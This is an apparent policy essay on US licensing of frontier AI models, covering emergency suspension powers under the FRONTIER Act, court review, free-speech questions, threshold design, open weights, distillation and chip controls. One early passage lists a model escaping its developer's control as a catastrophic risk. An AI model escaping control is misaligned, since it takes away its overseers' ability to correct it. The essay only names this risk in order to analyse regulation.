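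Another risk of emergency powers is that officials get used to them. In *Partisan Emergencies*, Glass (2025) describes presidents declaring emergencies when many people dispute that one exists, as President Trump did after Congress refused to pay for a border wall. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a Harvard paper, examines a more recent case, in which the administration used a declared energy emergency to speed up environmental reviews and keep coal and gas plants open past their planned retirement. The paper concludes that this differed significantly from past practice and had a doubtful legal basis.

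### What each safeguard can do

The other safeguards depend on having a standard in the statute, because a judge cannot tell whether officials refused a license improperly unless the law lists the proper grounds. A good standard also makes it harder to refuse a license because of what a model says. The FRONTIER Act, for example, recognizes only three ways for a model to create a catastrophic risk: giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could not honestly fit them into that list. But the bill requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no minimum probability, so one official might act on a 1-in-100 chance and another on a 1-in-100,000 chance.

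Written reasons make it harder for the agency to invent better ones after a company sues, because American courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it decided. If the reasons include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how a jailbreak works, the company and the judge could see the full version while the public saw a redacted one.

A deadline for deciding on an application stops officials from refusing it by never responding. A ban similarly needs an expiry date, because otherwise officials could leave it in place without ever reviewing it. However, Smith suggests that speed may be the agency's most important attribute, so lawmakers should avoid adding steps that do not improve the decision.

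The US Constitution does little to guarantee equal treatment of companies. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favor AI licensing and work for groups concerned with AI risk, examine the lawsuits that licensing might face in the United States. They describe a case in which a village would not connect a woman's home to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip of land for public use, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her claim in 2000, but a person in her position must show that the government had no rational basis for the difference. An AI agency could nearly always offer a rational basis for treating one company differently from another.

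Anthropic's June framework suggests a stricter rule, under which the agency would hold equally capable models to the same standards and ignore anything unrelated to their abilities or test record. If two models solved 70 and 71 percent of the same hacking tasks and had similar safeguards, the agency would have to explain why it blocked only one.

At a hearing, a company can correct the agency's factual mistakes. For example, officials might have tested an old version of the model or overlooked a filter that customers cannot remove. The hearing is more credible if the person running it did not make the original decision.

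Courts are more independent than the agency's own hearing officers, but judges know less about AI. They usually ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision sensibly, not whether they would have made the same decision. Courts are therefore better at catching missing reasons and inconsistent treatment than technical errors.

Reports to the legislature can reveal a pattern that no single lawsuit would. If one developer makes a fifth of the covered models but receives eight of the agency's ten orders, legislators can ask why. But they may not want to if the agency answers to a president of their own party.

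### Forty-five days without a court

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies most of these safeguards to a power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers frontier developers of any size. An order could be narrow, for instance cutting off only one group of customers. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

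The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment that the danger exists. Before issuing it, the secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order must describe the danger, give a preliminary basis for acting, and list what would end the order.

| Day | What happens |
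|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the hearing decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

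The table assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse within seven days of that decision.

At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary also makes the final decision and can choose the hearing officer, so the department judges its own work. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding about the current facts. The developer can ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

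These deadlines put pressure on the department. If the developer asks for a hearing and the secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The secretary cannot then issue a final order, because a final order can only replace a provisional order that is still in force. The secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. These rules protect developers from repeated temporary bans, but they could also put a dangerous model back on sale because a hearing ran late.

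The developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court on ordinary grounds, such as weak evidence, until a final order replaces it. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, no court can review it on those grounds. An official who wanted to hurt a company could therefore block its launch for 45 days and then let the order lapse. For a model that earns $10 million a day, this would cost the developer $450 million. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models unavailable for only 19 days, so a provisional order could have done the same without ordinary court review. Congress could close this gap by letting a judge review any provisional order after, for example, 14 days.

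The bill lets courts hear some constitutional claims immediately, but only claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's "structure or authority" under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but said the secretary had used it to punish criticism might not qualify. A judge might hear the case anyway, because courts usually require very clear language before they accept that Congress has barred a constitutional claim.

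Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might not learn for weeks why a model had disappeared. Four congressional committees would know within three days, however, and would get a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods, which section 8 does not require it to do.

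Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine for a single violation. The criminal penalty would probably worry its executives more, because anyone who willfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

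### The only lawful way to stop a model?

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the section. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue without waiting for a final order.

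This is an unusually strong limit on a president, but whether it applies depends on the reason for the action. The June 2026 export letter relied partly on the danger that models might reach foreign military intelligence services, and officials could give that reason again. The clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge could look beyond the stated reason, but the developer would need evidence of the real one. The clause also would not have prevented the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, because that concerned military systems.

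The word "imminent" creates an incentive for officials to describe a danger as less urgent, since they would sometimes have more freedom if they did. A secretary who thought a model would become catastrophic next week would have to follow section 8, with its deadlines and hearing, but one who expected the same danger in a year could try export law, which has fewer protections for the developer.

Informal pressure is harder to prohibit. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request like the one OpenAI accepted in June. But a company that has agreed to a request has little reason to sue over it. A president might also claim that the Constitution grants a power to protect the country and that no statute can take it away.

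### Tighter limits and what they cost

Anthropic offers legislators narrower versions of the power to stop a model. In one, the agency could act only on the framework's four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies well against an official with a grudge, who would have to find a real violation.

It would also leave the agency without authority to act in some emergencies. Intelligence officials might learn that criminals are using a model to prepare an attack on hospitals across the country, even though the developer has filed all its reports and a competent evaluator recently found the risk low. Without a violation, the agency could not order anything. It would have to persuade the developer to act voluntarily, or persuade someone to change a risk assessment, perhaps without being able to share classified evidence.

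In another version, the agency would have to sue to get any remedy. Judges can sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, but the agency would have to convince one with no AI expertise on short notice. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests that courts could fast-track the case, or that the agency could impose a temporary remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it.

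Anthropic's proposed temporary remedy would be nearly as fast as section 8 and would protect the developer better. Under section 8, the secretary can turn a temporary order into a lasting one, and a court reviews it only if the developer sues. Under Anthropic's version, the agency would need a court's support to keep the restriction in place. The drawback is that a judge could later let a dangerous model return because the agency could not prove its case in time.

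The Center for American Progress would also give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Its article does not explain how the override would work. Since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", Congress has generally been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law. The president can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019, Congress voted to end the border wall emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

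Congress could instead make each order expire unless Congress approved it, which would not require a two-thirds vote. But a dangerous model could then return because legislators were in recess or could not agree. The slow progress of AI bills in 2026 suggests that relying on quick approval would be risky.

| Design | Could officials stop the model on Saturday? | What would keep the restriction in place? |
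|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Yes | A final order from the secretary by day 45 |
| Anthropic, listed violations only | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, lawsuit only | Only if a judge agreed | The court's order |
| Anthropic, temporary remedy | Yes | A court's approval within a set period |
| Restriction with congressional override | Yes | Congress not canceling it |
| Restriction that needs congressional approval | Yes | A vote in both chambers |

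Anthropic's temporary remedy seems the best compromise, because it allows immediate action and guarantees an outside check. Lawmakers would still have to decide how long it lasts. Seven days might be too short to test a model properly, and 45 days is long enough to do serious commercial damage.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

If a model is speech, requiring a license to release it is a prior restraint, a government restriction on expression before it happens. American courts distrust such restraints. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. The 2026 rulings about Anthropic concerned the company's own criticism and its contract terms, so they do not settle the question.

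The closest precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. Lower courts treated his source code as speech because people used it to exchange ideas. An appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. The ruling does not bind other courts.

Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. A model's weights probably lack protection, because they only instruct a machine and nobody discusses them one by one. Text that people produce with a model is probably protected as their own speech, and readers have a right to receive it. The weak point in this argument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court may find it hard to separate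 what the model does from what people say with it.

Even if a court found that releasing a model is speech, licensing could survive. Mark and Scher list four requirements for a license that restrains speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A rule that ignores content, like a permit requirement for concerts in a park, need not meet all four. Tests for the ability to break into computers look more like rules about conduct, but a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen depends on the content of its answers. For a rule based on content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest.

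A 2010 Supreme Court decision would help the agency defend blocking a model before anyone had used it to build a weapon. The Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even when the ban stopped people from teaching those groups peaceful ways to resolve conflict, and it did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. A refusal based on the model's political opinions would almost certainly fail in court.

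Section 8 would have difficulty meeting the requirement of access to a court. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system, partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. If releasing a model is speech, a 45-day ban that no court can review on ordinary grounds might fail for the same reason. Anthropic's court-based versions would be less likely to be struck down.

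Stopping people from publishing AI research would be harder still. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a court did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An agency that wants to control a dangerous training method should therefore not assume it can forbid engineers to describe the method.

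### How much can Congress hand over?

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is lenient, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for violating it since the 1930s.

Two newer Supreme Court rulings matter more. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models and that Congress must grant it explicitly. They think the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defense, would be a weak basis for keeping a model off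 the market. In February 2026, the court also held that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs, which is another reason not to rely on an old statute for a new policy.

Even with clear legal authority, the agency could not write rules quickly. White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment often takes 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. The FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days for its main rules but requires the usual public comment. Approval to collect the same information from 10 or more companies can also take more than 200 days.

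Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. That would help an agency keep up with new models, but public comment lets outsiders point out a rule that favors one company. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect immediately and expire after a year unless the agency took public comment and then confirmed them.

### A hearing before or after?

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. This generally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much procedure is necessary, courts weigh the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden more safeguards would place on the government.

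Mark and Scher compare an AI license with a driver's license. Georgia used to suspend the license of an uninsured driver who had been in an accident and could not put up money to cover the possible damages, without first asking who was at fault. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to hold a hearing on that question first. An AI company would probably also have a right to a hearing before its license was suspended in an ordinary case. But in 1908 the Court let Chicago seize spoiled food first and hear the owner's objections later. So Section 8's power to act before a hearing would probably survive a legal challenge if the danger was immediate, but would be more vulnerable if an official had exaggerated the danger.

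A company that already holds a license has a stronger claim to it than one still applying. In a 1972 case, a professor whose one-year contract had ended had no right to a hearing about its renewal, because the contract had promised only one year. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that AI licenses should expire unless renewed, so that companies do not gain a permanent entitlement. Expiry would make a dangerous model easier to remove, but it would also let officials quietly punish a critic by declining to renew its license. A statute could prevent that by requiring the same reasons and hearing for refusing to renew a license as for revoking one.

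## Would licensing entrench large firms, and could it be evaded?

Licensing could favor large companies even if the agency treated every applicant fairly, because large companies can more easily afford to apply. The agency could also miss dangerous models if developers trained them abroad, kept them in-house or published the weights without permission.

### What a license would cost a small developer

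If a license cost every developer $50 million a year in security, testing, evaluators' fees and legal work, a developer that spends $10 billion a year would pay 0.5 percent of its budget, while one that spends $1 billion would pay 5 percent. The real gap would probably be smaller because some costs rise with size. A company with ten data centers, for example, has to secure all ten.

Waiting for a review could hurt the smaller developer more than the bill does. It spends about $2.7 million a day, so a 60-day review of its first product would use up about $164 million before it had anything to sell. The larger developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

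Guha and colleagues argue that licensing can entrench established firms. They compare AI with medicine, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and another found that novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. In their view, very demanding rules could act as a partial ban and leave the most advanced AI to a few large firms.

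The drug figure overstates the effect of regulation because it includes research that a company would need to do even without a regulator. Computing is also a bigger obstacle than paperwork for anyone trying to build a frontier model. Amodei argued in August 2026 that AI naturally concentrates economic power because powerful models take so much computing to train and run (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*). A $50 million license would add to this existing concentration. The objection is stronger when a rule applies to smaller developers whose models are well behind the best.

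### Do thresholds protect small firms?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thinks Amodei's rules would reach small models. On November 30, he called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

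Amodei replies, in Kahn's account, that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt developers with low revenue, small training budgets or less capable models. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, also puts its heaviest duties on very few companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis, counts roughly five in the top tier.

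Whether exemptions work depends on how lawmakers write them. Sacks objects to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he says is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he warned that a bill written by Anthropic with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable for any fixed compute threshold, because more developers cross it each year as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's June framework, which used the same threshold, exempted developers whose AI revenue and research spending were both below set limits. Very few start-ups exceed either limit, so a bill with the same exemption would not cover most of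 Silicon Valley.

His point about custom models is stronger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the FRONTIER Act counts both a model's original training and any later "substantial modification" toward the threshold. A regulator might therefore treat a start-up that spent $100,000 adapting a large downloaded model as a frontier developer, though the start-up's duties in the lowest tier would be fairly light.

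Other designs would place more requirements on such a company. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a license to develop applications using a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application significantly increased the model's abilities. Even so, thousands of ordinary software companies might have to apply, which is close to what Sacks fears.

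### A firm about to cross the line

An exemption also changes the behavior of companies just below its threshold. If the $50 million license applied from $1 billion of yearly spending, a developer that spent $990 million would pay no license fee, but expanding by $10 million would cost it $60 million, including the license. It might stop growing, or sell itself to a large company that already had a license, which would increase the concentration that the exemption was supposed to prevent.

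Companies respond to regulatory thresholds. French labor law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many French firms stay just below that size.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers and three-year measuring period make requirements increase more gradually, and a company could not evade those requirements by splitting in two, because its affiliates' spending counts toward its total. But the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending. A careful developer could therefore reach a higher tier sooner than a careless one with the same research budget. Congress could fix this by excluding safety spending from the total.

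It could also phase in the cost. If a developer paid 5 percent of its spending above $1 billion, up to $50 million, it would owe $5 million at $1.1 billion and the full $50 million at $2 billion. This works for fees, but most of the cost comes from the developer's own work on security and testing. The government would have to subsidize some of that work to phase in its cost the same way.

### Who writes the rules?

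Large companies can also gain by shaping the rules. They know more about the technology than legislators do, and they can afford to draft bills and send experts to explain them. Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially vulnerable to this, partly because researchers have linked lobbying by doctors' groups to more licensing in health care. CSIS found that the AI bills that passed in state legislatures were those that mirrored industry practice. Company influence could explain this, but so could legislators' preference for rules they knew companies could follow.

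Some people who want strict regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously and, for that reason, stop trusting him with so much power.

Checking who would lose from each clause is a better test than judging anyone's motives. Two of Amodei's positions would be costly for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for the opposite. Other details, such as the choice of threshold or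 evaluator, could still favor Anthropic, so legislators should have start-ups and academics examine any draft that a large developer supplies.

Sacks may have interests of his own, since *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of him, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. That would spare start-ups the fixed cost of a license. But Shavell's work on liability shows that the threat of damages has the least effect on companies with few assets, which are the ones Sacks most wants to spare from regulation.

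### When dangerous abilities get cheap

Lawmakers can protect more small firms by raising the threshold, but then more models go unlicensed. Guha and colleagues fear that licensing could burden small developers without covering the models that matter. The designs of many advanced systems are public, and so are the software and data for training them, so the number of models that deserve a regulator's attention is likely to grow.

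Falling prices add to the problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to hacking, an automated campaign that needs $130,000 worth of model use today would need $10,000 worth in a year. The estimate does not cover training costs, so it does not mean that a small group will soon be able to train its own frontier model.

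Training can also become more efficient, but at a different rate. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then in about two years a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that now takes 10^27. Soon afterwards, a law with a 10^26 threshold would no longer cover models of that ability. The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

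### Open weights and foreign developers

The easiest way to evade a licensing requirement is to download a model that someone else has already published. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. A licensing agency could have refused Meta permission to publish the weights, but could do little once they were public.

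The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A license could help limit resold access by making developers check who their customers are, but it could not recall open models that have already been released.

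An American law can apply to foreign developers, but it can't always be enforced against them. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sold its model to Americans would probably have to comply. The government could fine the company's American subsidiary or forbid American cloud companies to host its models. But it could do little to a company with no staff or assets in the United States that posted its weights online for free. Banning the use of those weights would deprive law-abiding businesses of a cheap product without stopping criminals from using it.

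### Copying a licensed model

Foreign developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. Their model may acquire some of the stronger model's abilities, but not the filters and monitoring that an agency required as conditions of the license.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that an unnamed American official said the US government saw distillation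 as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A license could require developers to look for customers who send suspiciously many questions, though a determined company could spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Temporarily withholding a new model from the general public would work better, because nobody can distill a model they cannot use. Delaying the release of American models would therefore also slow some of their foreign imitators, so the United States would lose less of its lead than critics of licensing might expect.

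### Moving abroad or staying inside

An American company could train its model in a country that has no licensing law. Congress could respond by requiring the company to have a license no matter where its chips are. The owners might then move the whole company abroad, but if the law also covered release, they would still need permission to sell the model in the United States. That would deter most commercial developers from moving, because few would give up American customers.

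A company that used its model only internally would have less to lose, and the agency might never hear of the model unless an employee reported it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Only the licensed assessors must tell the commerce secretary about an imminent danger, and they would work for only about five companies. Restoring the protections would be an easy way to find out about the other companies.

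### Controls on chips and cloud computing

The chips used for training are harder to hide or copy than software, so ControlAI would require a separate license for any cloud provider or data center that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. License holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

A data center running at exactly that speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody could train a model that large in a single center below the limit. But a developer that linked 100 such centers could finish in about four months. None of the centers would need a license, and no single center's records would show the size of the whole project, so the agency would also need chipmakers' sales records to detect it.

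Guha and colleagues doubt that hardware controls would stay effective for long. Companies have altered products to avoid export controls, and checks on cloud customers may reveal less as models need less compute. The checks also don't cover a finished model running on two desktop computers. They would be most useful for the next generation of models, if those still need enormous data centers.

### Could countries adopt matching rules?

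If American allies had similar licensing laws, developers would gain less by moving. The allies could also accept one another's licenses, so a company would go through one review instead of five. This would help small developers most. Guha and colleagues think it would still be hard to stop developers in other countries.

The most important of those is China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. These aims may conflict, because China would have to accept limits proposed by a country that was trying to hold it back. But the controls also give the United States something to offer in a negotiation.

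Governments have begun to cooperate. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed it, according to VandeHei and Allen. Countries can use a hotline to warn each other after an accident, but shared licensing would also require each country to check that the others were enforcing the rules.

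### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders need four months to fix most of them, and an open-weight model with the same ability will appear after six months. If an agency lets only trusted defenders use the new model at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, they can fix most of the flaws two months before criminals get the same ability. If the open-weight model appears after three months instead, the defenders will still have fixed many of the flaws.

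Delay is less valuable when the defense takes years, as with developing and stockpiling vaccines against an engineered disease. But governments could use the time to tighten other controls. Guha and colleagues argue that poorly regulated laboratories may be a greater source of biological risk than language models. In an appendix, they show that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers toward a dangerous pathogen as chatbots had given in a 2023 study. That comparison is weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026. Still, rules for laboratories and their suppliers would work whether a criminal used a licensed model, a Chinese one or a library book.

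### The case for open release

Defenders of open-weight models argue that openness improves safety. Anyone can examine such a model, including researchers whom no company would give access, and Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could impede useful safety research and favor a handful of rich companies. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (Beren, 2024) credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety and argues that regulation should favor new entrants because spreading power over AI is safer. The claim about progress is one writer's judgment, but outsiders can change an open model's weights and study what happens, which they cannot do through a company's chatbot.

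Open models also limit what the large companies can charge, as Patience points out. They let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to a developer. A rule that ended open release would therefore strengthen the companies that critics of licensing already worry about.

Few university researchers would need a license, because almost none can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. But they would have fewer large models to study if companies stopped publishing them. Volunteers who improve a published model would need a license if the law counted their work as development, and they might have no company to hold it and no way to monitor users. Lawmakers could exempt noncommercial research and small modifications, and require developers to give outside researchers secure access to models too dangerous to publish.

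For the most capable open models, ordinary license conditions could amount to a ban, since nobody can monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. An agency could instead consider how much danger a new release would add to that from models already public. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is free to download, refusing an American one would protect almost nobody. The agency would have to test the new model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. It would also need a fixed limit on total danger. Otherwise, it could approve a series of slightly more dangerous models until it allowed one it would have refused at the start.
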